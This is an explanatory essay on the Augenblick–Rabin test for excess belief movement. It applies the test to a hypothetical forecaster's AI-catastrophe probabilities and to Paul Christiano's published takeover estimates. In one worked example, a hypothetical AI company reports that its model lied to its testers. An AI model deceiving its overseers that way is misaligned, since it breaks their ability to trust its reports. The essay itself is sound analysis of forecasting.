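# Testing one forecaster's AI forecasts for excess belief movement

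## What the test asks of a forecaster

Researchers and commentators who follow advanced AI often publish a probability that it will end in catastrophe and revise it as the technology changes. Suppose a forecaster named Nora states every January her probability that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity before 2100. Her numbers so far are 10%, 30%, 15% and 35%. They form a belief stream, which is a dated sequence of one person's probabilities for one fixed event. A reader may feel that Nora's stream changes too much but find it harder to say what is wrong with it.

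Criticising Nora's forecasts by going through her evidence year by year requires an independent judgment of what that evidence meant. For example, a critic would have to decide whether the events before she tripled her number justified tripling it. People who disagree with Nora about AI will probably disagree about that too. Waiting for the outcome doesn't help either, because calibration can only be judged over many finished forecasts. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days that got an 80% forecast, but Nora has made only one forecast, and its outcome isn't known yet.

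The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) take another approach in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. In their opening example, Abigail gives the Republicans a 35% chance of winning the next presidential election. Her probability jumps to 54% and then 78% after two revelations, and drops to 44% after an economic forecast. They call their method "agnostic" because it takes no position on what any of this news should have meant to her. They ask whether someone who reasons correctly, from any evidence at all, would often produce a sequence of that shape. Their principle is that changes of belief should, on average, bring a gain in certainty. Nora's changes have brought no such gain, since after moves of 20, 15 and 20 points she is at 35%, closer to 50% than when she began. Without considering her evidence, that is about all anyone can say against her, and so far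 it is only a reason to investigate further.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Looking harder takes an exact account of what correct reasoning would be, and the arithmetic is easier in odds than in probabilities. Picture 100 futures that seem equally likely to Nora. At 10%, ten of them contain the catastrophe and ninety do not, so her odds are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Now suppose an AI company reports that its newest model lied to its testers. Nora thinks the chance of such a report this year was 60% if the catastrophe is on its way and 20% if it is not. The first figure is three times the second, and that 3 is the likelihood ratio of the report: how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. To update, she multiplies her odds by it. Odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, which is 1 to 3, which is 25%. (Counting futures gives the same answer. The report turns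 up in six of the ten bad futures and eighteen of the ninety others, and six out of twenty-four is a quarter.)

A ratio below 1 lowers the odds, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged. So a report that was bound to appear either way should not change Nora's odds, however frightening it is.

The same arithmetic, run backwards, gives the strength of evidence that each of Nora's revisions implies. Going from 10% to 30% requires a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. The fall to 15% requires a ratio of about 0.41, meaning that the year's evidence was about 2.4 times as probable if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. The rise to 35% requires a ratio of about 3.1. None of these ratios is extreme. Five heads in a row favour a coin that lands heads three times in four over a fair one by a ratio of about 7.6. Nobody can fault Nora on a single step without knowing what she saw, so if something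 is wrong, it has to lie in the steps taken together.

### The martingale property

The rule that ties the steps together is the martingale property: a rational forecaster's present probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. (A martingale, in mathematics, is a quantity whose expected next value is its current value, like the purse of a gambler in a fair game.)

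Before Nora knows whether the company will report anything, she puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%, or ten of 100 possible futures. A report appears in 24 of those futures, and six of the 24 contain the catastrophe, so a report will move her to 25%. The absence of a report is also evidence, because it is more likely if all is well. Only four of the 76 futures without a report contain the catastrophe, so in those she will drop to about 5.3%. Weighted by their chances, her later probabilities average 0.24 × 25% + 0.76 × 5.3% ≈ 10%. This average must equal her starting probability because the two later probabilities only divide the same ten catastrophic futures into two groups, six with a report and four without.

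In symbols, for an event H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up,

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E),

where P(H | E) is the probability of H once E is known. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives the rule this way and illustrates it with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee complained in 1631 that a wicked life proved an accused woman guilty and a good life proved it too, since witches pretend to virtue. If both findings raise the probability of guilt, the accusers should have held the higher probability before they inquired. A forecaster makes the same mistake who would raise the probability of catastrophe if a new model failed a safety test, and would also raise it if the model passed, on the ground that it must be hiding something.

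Suppose that Nora is now at 15% but expects to be at 25% next January, on average, across everything she thinks might happen. Whatever makes her expect the rise is something she knows today, so her current forecast should already account for it. This argument for the rule assumes that she expects to learn in the meantime and to reason properly about what she learns. Someone who expects to be brainwashed has no reason to adopt the brainwashed opinion early. The rule is closely related to Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle in philosophy, which holds that if a person supposes they will later give an event some particular probability, their probability for the event on that supposition should be the same.

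The martingale property allows a rise and a fall to have different probabilities, as long as likely small moves in one direction balance unlikely large moves in the other. If Nora's forecast is 10%, she might see a 5% chance that the coming year will bring something bad enough to raise it to 40%. An uneventful year then has to lower it to about 8.4%, so she can be 95% confident that her forecast will fall slightly.

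The property also concerns Nora's own expectations, which readers can't see. They see only one of the paths she averaged over. Augenblick and Rabin therefore use a consequence of the property that appears in the published numbers, namely that a rational forecaster's beliefs move, on average, by as much as their uncertainty falls.

### Repeated counting

One way to break the rule is to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose Nora, at 10%, reads a paper in which a new model scores far above its predecessors on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) for designing viruses. She judges that the result has a likelihood ratio of 3 and moves to 25%. A week later, a newspaper report on the result alarms her again, and she multiplies her odds by 3 again, reaching 50%. Then a colleague whose judgment she respects raises his own forecast after reading the same paper, and she multiplies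 by 3 a third time, reaching 75%. All three updates rest on one benchmark result, which by her own estimate justified a forecast of 25%.

This is repeated counting, which means updating more than once on the same underlying evidence. It violates the martingale property because Nora's later rises were predictable from what she already knew. Once the paper was out, she could have guessed that newspapers would cover it and that colleagues would react.

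The story and the colleague may still be evidence. The correct likelihood ratio for a second item compares how probable that item was if a catastrophe is coming with how probable it was if not, *given that Nora already knew the first*. If the newspaper would have run the story either way, the ratio is 1 and the story adds nothing. The colleague may be a biologist who would have dismissed a badly made benchmark, so his change of mind would add something. A ratio of 1.2 would take Nora from 25% to 29%. Repeated counting is therefore a matter of degree, and an outsider who knows only that two pieces of news had a common source cannot tell how much of the second update was a mistake.

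People make this mistake in laboratory experiments. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, studied how people learn from sources that overlap, as news reports do. Many participants ignored the double-counting, and their beliefs moved too far as a result. Participants differed a good deal, so the finding makes it reasonable to suspect any given forecaster of repeated counting, but not to assume it. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, modeled a group whose members all make this mistake. In their model, a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected they are, as well as on how accurate they are. This matters for the colleague's changed forecast because, if Nora and her colleagues all read one another, an early opinion, possibly her own, can come back to her through several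 of them.

A forecaster can also count old evidence again just by recalling it. For example, a forecaster might read a new argument against catastrophe, review the old reasons for worry in order to answer it, and end up more worried than before. The forecast already reflected those reasons. Only the argument was new, and if it had any force, the probability of catastrophe should have fallen.

In all these cases the evidence returns later, and each return can produce a separate dated change in the belief stream. Overlapping evidence can also distort a forecast made in a single sitting. Suppose Nora starts from 10%, lists five arguments for catastrophe, and gives each a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying the ratios gives 32, which raises her forecast to 78%. If all five arguments are versions of a single observation, such as that models are improving faster than anyone's ability to check them,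 the combined ratio should be 2 and her forecast should be 18%.

Salamon and Rayhawk, in *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, warn against this after giving an example in which multiplying is correct. Jane and James each start with a 20% probability that a coin is a trick coin, one that lands heads 75% of the time. Jane flips it five times and gets five heads, a likelihood ratio of about 7.5, which takes her to 65%. James flips it five times and gets four heads and a tail, a ratio of about 2.5, which takes him to 39%. When they pool their evidence, the ratios multiply to about 19 and the probability rises to 83%. This is correct because the ten flips were separate. If James had only watched Jane's five flips and they had still multiplied their ratios, they would have passed 93% on evidence that supports 65%.

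Timing greatly affects what a reader can see in a published record. If Nora counts the same evidence again later, the record can show several separate moves. If she multiplies arguments together all at once, it shows one move, or none if she does this before publishing her first number. Even when there is a move, a reader can't tell its cause from its size. Her step from 10% to 30% could be a response to one discovery with a likelihood ratio of 3.9, or just as well to a discovery with a ratio of 1.57, worth a rise to about 15%, that she counted three times.

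### Where the test came from

The best-known precursor to judging beliefs by how much they move comes from finance. Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, compared American stock prices from 1871 to 1979 with the dividends that companies later paid. If a price is the best available forecast of the value of those dividends, its errors must be unrelated to the forecast, because otherwise investors could use the relation to improve it. The forecast should therefore vary less than the value it forecasts, but prices varied far more. Even in the Depression, dividends fell substantially below their long-run trend in only four years, by 10 to 25%, and Shiller concluded that later dividends could not justify the crash of 1929 to 1932. The argument assumes that investors always expect the same return, so a critic can reject that assumption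 without concluding that investors are irrational.

Probabilities are easier to work with here because they run from 0 to 1, and a forecaster who learns the outcome ends at one or the other. Mertens and Zamir (1977), in *The maximal variation of a bounded martingale*, studied how far a quantity confined to that range can be expected to move while obeying the martingale property. They measured movement by the absolute size of each change. The expected total of these changes is not fixed, and its maximum keeps growing with the number of steps. The expected total of squared changes is fixed, and Augenblick and Rabin point out that Mertens and Zamir noted this in a footnote, without comment. To Augenblick and Rabin's knowledge, nobody before them had used the relationship to test whether people update rationally. They circulated their test as a working paper in 2019, and the published version,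 Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, applies it to the beliefs of individuals, algorithms and markets.

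## Why movement should match the fall in uncertainty

Testing Nora's forecasts of 10%, 30%, 15% and 35% requires one number that measures how much she changed her mind and one that measures how much certainty she gained.

Call the first probability in a belief stream p₀, the next p₁, and the latest pₙ. Movement is the sum of the squared changes:

m = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁)²

Nora's changes were +0.20, −0.15 and +0.20. Their squares are 0.04, 0.0225 and 0.04, so her movement is 0.1025.

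The uncertainty of a probability p is u = p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome scored as 1 or 0. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Suppose Nora gives a catastrophe a 10% chance, and scores it as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. She expects her forecast to miss the score by 0.9 one time in ten and by 0.1 otherwise, so the average squared miss is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, which equals 0.1 × 0.9.

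Uncertainty reduction is the uncertainty at the start of a period minus the uncertainty at its end, r = u₀ − uₙ. Nora's uncertainty was 0.09 at the start and is 0.2275 now that her forecast is 35%. Her uncertainty reduction is −0.1375, which is negative because she has become less certain. Excess movement is movement minus uncertainty reduction, m − r, which for Nora is 0.1025 + 0.1375 = 0.24. A rational forecaster's excess movement has an expected value of zero.

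When researchers have many streams, they also calculate normalized excess movement, which is average movement divided by average uncertainty reduction. It should be near 1, and a value of 1.2 means 20% more movement than expected. The ratio isn't useful for Nora alone because her uncertainty reduction is negative.

### The proof

Augenblick and Rabin need only some school algebra and the martingale property. Take a single step, from an old probability p to a new one q. Its excess movement is

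(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)]

= q² − 2pq + p² − p + p² + q − q²

= 2p² − 2pq − p + q

= (2p − 1)(p − q).

While Nora's forecast is p, she knows the factor 2p − 1. She doesn't know q, but the martingale property makes its expected value equal to p. The expected value of p − q is therefore zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by a known number. The same reasoning applies to each later step, whatever her forecast is by then. The excess movement of a whole stream is the sum over its steps, so its expected value is also zero, which means that expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction over any period.

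We can check this with the company's report about its lying model. The report had a 24% chance of appearing, which would move Nora from 10% to 25%. Without it, she would drop to about 5.3%. Her expected movement is 0.24 × 0.0225 + 0.76 × 0.00224 ≈ 0.0071. Her expected uncertainty afterwards is 0.24 × 0.1875 + 0.76 × 0.0499 ≈ 0.0829, which is 0.0071 below the 0.09 she started with. Movement and the fall in uncertainty match only on average, since her uncertainty more than doubles if the report appears.

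The martingale property restricts the average of the next change but not its size. Nora may know that an important set of test results is due in March and expect a big revision then. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, apply the same statistic to language models that choose which experiments to run next. They point out that a small update is also foreseeable, once most of the possible results are in. Expected movement still equals the expected fall in uncertainty when the size of an update is predictable.

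The proof averages over possible futures, weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin assume that the starting probability is right, an assumption that deserves more suspicion. If someone gives a 10% probability to each event in a class where 30% happen, and then learns each outcome in one go, their average movement will be 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25 instead of 0.09. The excess comes from the wrong starting probability, even if they handle every piece of evidence perfectly.

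When a stream has resolved, its final uncertainty is zero, so the uncertainty reduction equals the starting uncertainty, and expected movement is p₀(1 − p₀). A rational forecaster who starts at 10% should expect a total movement of 0.09, whether the evidence arrives all at once or in many small pieces. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, rely on this when they study betting and financial markets, where nobody knows what process generates the news.

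### Two coins and a politician

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the result with someone who watches two fair coin tosses, one after the other, and forecasts the probability that both land heads. The forecast starts at 25%, and the two tosses have four equally likely outcomes.

| Tosses | Belief stream | Movement | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 | +2/16 |
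| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 | −2/16 |
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 | +2/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 | −2/16 |

The mean movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75, as it should. None of the four streams has a movement of 3/16, even though all of them come from flawless reasoning. In this example, a perfect forecaster shows excess movement half of the time.

If the forecaster sees both coins at once, the forecast jumps from 25% to 100% a quarter of the time, a movement of 9/16. Otherwise it drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. The mean movement is again 3/16.

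Their other example produces much more lopsided streams. A politician will win an election unless he commits a gaffe before polling day, and the chance of a gaffe is the same each week. If that chance is one half and three weeks remain, his probability of winning is 1/8. It doubles with each week he survives and falls to zero if he commits a gaffe. Movement is 1/64 if the gaffe comes in the first week, 5/64 if it comes in the second, and 21/64 if he reaches the third, whether or not he commits one then. Weighted by their chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, these average 7/64, or 1/8 × 7/8.

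If the campaign lasts a hundred days and the chance of a gaffe is only about one in 950 each day, the candidate starts with a 90% chance of winning. In nine campaigns out of ten, he makes no gaffe. The forecast rises by about a tenth of a percentage point a day until it reaches 100%, and its total movement is only about 0.0001. In the tenth campaign, a gaffe drops the forecast from above 90% to zero, and movement is about 0.9. Average movement across all the campaigns is 0.09, and nearly all of it comes from the rare collapses.

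A forecaster who starts at 10% and thinks that an AI catastrophe, if it comes, will come without warning should lower the forecast slightly every quiet year. The movement in such a record would be hundreds of times smaller than the reduction in uncertainty, even though nothing was wrong with the forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin therefore conclude that a single stream, however still, can never show that a forecaster moves too little. This limit does not apply to excess movement.

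### Drift back towards 50%

The formula for one step, (2p − 1)(p − q), also shows what kind of mistake the test can find. The factor 2p − 1 is positive above 50% and negative below it, so excess movement is positive when a forecast above 50% falls or one below 50% rises. Both are changes in the direction of 50%, and each percentage point counts for more the further from 50% the change begins. Augenblick and Rabin therefore interpret the statistic as a measure of the tendency to drift back towards 50%, where uncertainty is greatest.

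Nora's three steps contribute +0.16, −0.06 and +0.14. All her forecasts have been below 50%, so each rise adds to her excess movement and each fall subtracts from it. But a rise and an equal fall don't cancel out. A rise from 10% to 30% adds 0.16, while the return to 10% subtracts only 0.08 because it starts closer to 50%. A forecaster who repeated that round trip every two years would add 0.08 of excess movement each time. One who climbed from 10% to 35% and stayed there would also show excess movement, without ever having reversed. When someone's forecasts stay low, both wavering and steady upward drift can raise the statistic, so one has to look at the forecasts themselves to tell which happened.

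At exactly 50%, the factor 2p − 1 is zero, so the test cannot detect a predictable move. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a set of forecasts that all move from 50% to 75%. Such a predictable rise violates the martingale property, but movement and uncertainty reduction are both 0.0625 for each forecast, so excess movement is zero. A long drift towards one outcome can also produce almost no excess movement. If a forecaster goes from 10% to 90% in steps of one point, the excess movement below 50% nearly cancels the deficit above it, leaving a total of 0.008.

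The test could replace 2p − 1 with any number the forecaster already knows before the change, and the average product would still be zero. Using the previous change, for instance, gives the usual test for autocorrelation, which checks whether rises tend to follow rises or falls. That test is better at detecting a forecaster who overreacts to news and corrects the mistake one period later. But it requires choosing how long a period is, which is awkward when people publish forecasts at irregular intervals. Augenblick and Rabin's factor doesn't require this choice because it depends only on the current probability.

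### Why the changes are squared

Adding up the absolute changes, which gives 0.55 for Nora, doesn't work as a measure of movement because the average total can't always match the fall in uncertainty. In the two-coin example, the forecaster starts at 25% and ends up certain whether the tosses are seen one at a time or together, so uncertainty falls by the same amount on any definition. But the average total differs. When the forecaster sees the tosses one at a time, the absolute changes total 0.75 if the first coin lands heads and 0.25 if it lands tails, for an average of 0.5. When both coins appear at once, the average is 0.375.

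Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, prove this in general. They ask which measures of the information in a piece of news can be paired with a measure of uncertainty so that the expected information always equals the expected fall in uncertainty. No ordinary distance between beliefs can be paired in this way with any measure of uncertainty.

The problem with adding up absolute changes gets worse as the steps get smaller. A forecaster who starts at 50% and moves up or down ten points with equal probability takes 25 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%. On average, the absolute changes total 2.5 and the squared changes total 25 × 0.01 = 0.25. With one-point steps, the forecaster takes 2,500 steps on average, so the absolute total rises to 25, but the squared total is still 2,500 × 0.0001 = 0.25. *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and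 Repeated Games* (Neyman, 2012) notes from earlier work that the largest absolute total a rational forecaster could expect also grows with the square root of the number of steps.

Counting reversals would be even worse. Augenblick and Rabin imagine two politicians who take turns risking a gaffe, with a one-in-a-thousand chance each turn, and the first to commit one loses. A rational observer's forecast alternates between 49.975% and 50.025%, and has about a 90% chance of doing so 100 times in a row. Those 100 changes add up to a movement of only 0.000025.

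Squares also have a practical meaning under the Brier score, which penalizes a forecaster by the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. If Nora's belief has risen to 30% but she keeps saying 10%, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. If she says 30%, it is 0.21. The difference, 0.04, is the squared change from 10% to 30%. So movement adds up how much each revision reduced her expected penalty, judged by her belief at the time, and uncertainty is the penalty she still expects. Frankel and Kamenica show that every workable pair of measures arises from some decision problem in this way.

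The best-known alternative pair comes from information theory. It measures uncertainty by Shannon entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), and each change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new belief q from the old belief p, q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). Expected divergence equals the expected fall in entropy, by the same argument as before. The excess in one step becomes log(p/(1 − p)) × (p − q), so the logarithm of the odds replaces 2p − 1. Both are zero at 50%, but the logarithm grows in size without limit towards 0% and 100%. This version would suit forecasters who work with very low probabilities, since a move from 0.1% to 2% is tiny when squared. It is also harsher on them, because anyone who says 0% and later changes their mind has infinite movement. Augenblick and Rabin claim only that the squared formulas are transparent and familiar to economists, not that they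 are the best choice.

### A running total

Nora's question won't resolve for decades, so her final movement is of little use to anyone now. The equality has a direct consequence that helps. Add her movement so far to her current uncertainty, and call the sum s. When she goes from p to q, movement rises by (q − p)² and uncertainty changes from p(1 − p) to q(1 − q), so s changes by

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)],

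which is the excess movement of that step. Its expected value is zero, so s is itself a martingale. It can never be negative, because neither squares nor p(1 − p) can be.

When a stream resolves, no uncertainty is left, so s equals the total movement. Before then, s is the total movement a rational forecaster should expect by the time the stream resolves. Nora's s started at 0.09, the total she should have expected in her first January, and has since gone to 0.25, 0.19 and 0.33. The latest value is the sum of the 0.1025 her forecast has already moved and the 0.2275 she should still expect from 35%.

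The running total behaves like the money of a gambler who plays a fair game and cannot go into debt. Nora's total has grown to 3.7 times its starting value in three rounds. That can happen by luck, but such a total rarely grows to many times its starting value, so we can set a cutoff for a single stream before anyone knows the outcome.

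## Turning published statements into a record that can be tested

Nora's forecasts are easy to test because she gives a number for the same event every January. Most people who forecast AI give their numbers in interviews, essays and lectures, and the question varies from one to the next. A critic therefore has to assemble a belief stream from these statements before calculating anything.

Before looking up the forecaster's numbers, the critic should write down one event and one calendar deadline, such as "AI kills at least a tenth of humanity before 2100". Anyone who has already seen the numbers can pick the wording that makes them move the most. The critic should then find every dated probability the forecaster has given for that event, including small changes that journalists missed.

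Forecasters may also change their definitions. Suppose that in her third January Nora starts to count a permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe too. Her 30% and her 15% then refer to different events, so the critic should leave out the step between them. The remaining steps still make a fair test because every step has an expected excess movement of zero. Nora's excess movement would be 0.16 + 0.14 = 0.30 instead of 0.24. But the omission is fair only if the new definition had nothing to do with the news. A forecaster who redefines "human-level AI" in the month when a new model meets the old definition may be removing the largest move in the record, so the critic should mark such a step for readers.

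Finally, if the outcome is known, the critic adds it to the end of the stream as 0% or 100%, since forecasters seldom record it themselves. Augenblick and Rabin point out that without the outcome, someone who reasons perfectly about evidence from the wrong process would pass the test. A forecaster might climb from 50% to 95% because of false rumours and show no sign of a problem until the event fails to happen. The fall from 95% to zero then adds 0.855 of excess movement. When Augenblick and Rabin studied a large forecasting project, they added the outcome to each stream and found a normalized excess movement of 1.20. Without the outcomes, the figure was 1.32 because the average fall in uncertainty was less than half as large.

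### Paul Christiano's statements

The AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecasts show how hard these steps can be to apply to a real person. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and by November 2026 he sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In April 2023 he published a list of probabilities, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* turns into diagrams. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, with 15 points from systems that humans build and 7 from systems that AI builds later. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years, which combines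 the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes and another 15% for everything else.

People who quote Christiano can easily confuse these events. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), published a month before the list, puts him at 10–20% among estimates of the risk of human extinction. His own 20% was for the death of most humans, a broader event. Bove (2023), covering a podcast interview from around the time of the list, opens with the chance that AI could "take control of humanity and even annihilate it", two outcomes that Christiano's list treats separately.

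Christiano's next prominent statements came at lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He put no number on "high". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said it was hard to say what a high risk was, but that a takeover in that time was "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as rapidly as possible. He hoped the true figure was lower because governments might intervene.

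A week later, in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave numbers for a shorter period. He called takeover within the next year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and put the risk significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them down much. The headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) is more precise than the remark, which would also fit 5% or 20%. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the message as a 50% chance that things "end disastrously" if we press ahead as fast as we can, and gives no deadline.

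| Date | Event | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI takeover | None | None | 22% |
| April 2023 | Most humans die | Ten years after powerful AI | None | 20% |
| April 2023 | Future irreversibly messed up | Ten years after powerful AI | None | 46% |
| 9 November 2026 | AI takeover | November 2029 | None | "High" |
| 9 November 2026 | AI takeover | November 2029 | Development as rapid as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
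| 16 November 2026 | AI takeover | November 2027 | None | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence | November 2027 | Developers do not slow down | About 1/3 |

No two rows match on all three of event, deadline and condition, so each belief stream in the table has only one entry. Squaring the difference between 50% and 22% would therefore not measure belief movement.

The rows do limit one another, because a takeover by 2027 is also a takeover at some time. If Christiano now gives about 10% to the first, he must give at least that to the second, so 22% would still be consistent. The coin flip could narrow the range further, but he did not say how likely he thought it was that development would continue as rapidly as possible. If he thought the chance was 44%, that path alone would contribute 0.44 × 50% = 22%, and any higher chance would mean that his forecast of takeover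 had risen since 2023. We can only find out his excess movement by asking him the 2023 question again. It is zero if his probability of a takeover at any time is still 22%, and 0.21 if that probability is now 60%.

A forecast conditional on development continuing at full speed need not equal the average of its later values, because Nora, for example, might learn about both the danger and the speed from the same news. The averaging works only over futures in which the condition holds. A critic should therefore record conditional forecasts separately and test them only if the condition comes true.

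In *Paul Christiano*, a 2023 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano also gave a 15% chance of advanced AI by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. His one-in-three chance of superintelligence by November 2027 would imply a chance of at least one in three by 2030. If both interviews concerned the same kind of AI, and if he were sure that developers would not slow down, his forecast for 2030 would have at least doubled, and the excess movement would be at least 0.13. Either assumption could be wrong, but these forecasts are closer to a usable record than anything he has said about takeover.

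### Mean and median years

Many forecasters name a year instead of a probability. A rational forecaster's mean year can fall several times in a row. Suppose Nora's mean year for human-level AI is 2050 and falls to 2045, then 2040, then 2035 in successive Januaries. Each time, she may have thought there was a 99% chance of steady progress, which would move her mean five years earlier, and a 1% chance of discovering an obstacle, which would move it 495 years later. Her expected change would then be zero, since 0.99 × 5 = 0.01 × 495, and the chance of three falls in a row would be about 97%.

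Augenblick and Rabin prove more generally that, for any sequence of expected values, there is a process with some set of possible outcomes that makes a rational forecaster arbitrarily likely to report exactly that sequence. Their example is an expected value that bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times. If the outcome had to be 0 or 1, the expected value would be a probability and this sequence would be extraordinarily rare. But it could be common if the outcome could be ten billion or minus ten billion, because a tiny chance of an enormous change in the opposite direction could balance each bounce.

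Their proof allows outcomes arbitrarily far off in both directions, but AI cannot arrive before the present. This limits how often a forecaster's mean arrival year can rise. In January 2027, a rational forecaster with a mean of 2040 can give at most a 57% chance to a rise to 2050, because the possible future means must average 2040 and none can be earlier than January 2027. Falls have no such limit, because arrival could be arbitrarily late. So a critic who looks only at the means might object to many large rises, but never to a run of falls like Nora's.

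Testing a forecaster's changes requires knowing how large a change they thought possible, which can be measured by the variance of their forecast. Augenblick and Rabin show that the expected sum of squared changes in the mean equals the expected fall in the variance. For example, someone who thinks 2030 and 2050 are equally likely has a mean of 2040 and a variance of 100. When they learn which is right, their mean moves by ten years, a squared change of 100, and their variance falls from 100 to zero.

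The same comparison can rule out an excuse. Nora's story about the rare obstacle implies an expected squared change of 0.99 × 5² + 0.01 × 495² = 2,475 in a single year. Her variance can't fall by more than its initial value, so her initial standard deviation must have been at least about 50 years. If she had published a standard deviation of ten years, her story would contradict it.

For a forecast that ends with a known arrival date, the critic needs only the initial variance, which equals the expected total squared movement of the mean. If the variance is missing, the mean and the earliest and latest possible dates set an upper limit on it. A forecaster with a mean of 2040 who is sure that AI will arrive between 2027 and 2127 should expect a total squared movement of at most 13 × 87 = 1,131, which would still allow eleven revisions of ten years each. A more basic problem is that anyone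 who gives some probability to human-level AI never arriving has no finite mean year.

Medians avoid that last problem, which is one reason to prefer them for ordinary purposes, but they need not obey the martingale property. Suppose Nora gives 60% to arrival in 2030 and 40% to arrival in 2060, and expects to learn next January which it will be. Her median today is 2030. Next January it has a 60% chance of being 2030 and a 40% chance of being 2060, for an average of 2042. She therefore expects her median to rise by twelve years, even though she has made no mistake. Her mean is 2042 today, and its expected value next January is also 2042.

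A median can also change a lot when belief has hardly changed. If Nora's probability for 2030 falls from 51% to 49%, her median moves thirty years later, while the movement in her probability is only 0.0004. A median can also move later every year for a good reason. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year, if it has not arrived already, always has a median in the fourteenth year ahead. So the old complaint that human-level AI is always the same number of years away is not enough to show an error.

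### One deadline, or several bins

The practical solution is to turn dates back into probabilities. If a forecaster publishes a whole distribution each time, as the AI Futures Project does, the critic can read off the probability of arrival by the end of a fixed year, such as 2035. These probabilities form an ordinary belief stream that will resolve by the end of 2035 at the latest.

Some forecasters already give probabilities for events with a deadline. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts about 20% on an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's figure can be recorded as it is, but Kokotajlo's is only a lower limit. Erdil also gives a median of 2040 for a different event, full automation, which provides a single probability of 50% by 2040. If his median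 later moved to 2035, a critic would know that his probability for 2040 was now at least 50%, but would have to assume a shape for the distribution to estimate it more precisely. A second published percentile would make that estimate much better.

Phrases like "in the next ten years" need the same treatment because the deadline moves with the date of the statement. Suppose a forecaster says in 2023 that the chance of catastrophe in the next ten years is 10%, and repeats the sentence in 2026. The second statement covers the years to 2036 and, if the risk is spread evenly over them, implies about a 7% chance by 2033. The forecast for the original deadline has therefore fallen, although the wording is the same.

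The choice of deadline can matter a great deal. Suppose Nora spreads her forecast for human-level AI over three bins and revises it a year later:

| Arrival | First January | Next January | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 20% | 40% | +0.12 |
| 2030 to 2039 | 50% | 40% | 0 |
| 2040 or later, or never | 30% | 20% | −0.04 |

The excess a critic would find in this revision depends on which cutoff year they had chosen. It would be 0.12 for arrival before 2030 and −0.04 for arrival before 2040, where the probability rises from 70% to 80%.

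Augenblick and Rabin show that the critic can add up the excess movement of all the bins, because each bin is a yes-or-no event with its own belief stream and an expected excess movement of zero, so the expected sum is also zero. Nora's sum is 0.08. Summing over bins inflates both movement and uncertainty (with only two bins, it exactly doubles them), so normalized excess movement is a better way to compare a binned record with a single-deadline record. The sum also doesn't account for the distance between bins, so a point of probability that moves from the 2020s to the 2030s counts as much as one that moves from the 2020s to never. If a forecaster mostly moves probability between neighbouring years, the critic should use wide bins and choose their edges before computing anything.

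### Missing dates and chosen dates

Real records have gaps, but the test still applies to them. If Nora had said nothing in her second January, her stream would be 10%, 15% and 35%, which is also the stream of a forecaster who received two years of news at once. Her measured excess would be 0.18 instead of 0.24. Gaps therefore leave out some of the movement, good or bad, but they don't make a rational forecaster look irrational on average. The same holds if she overlooked some of the news.

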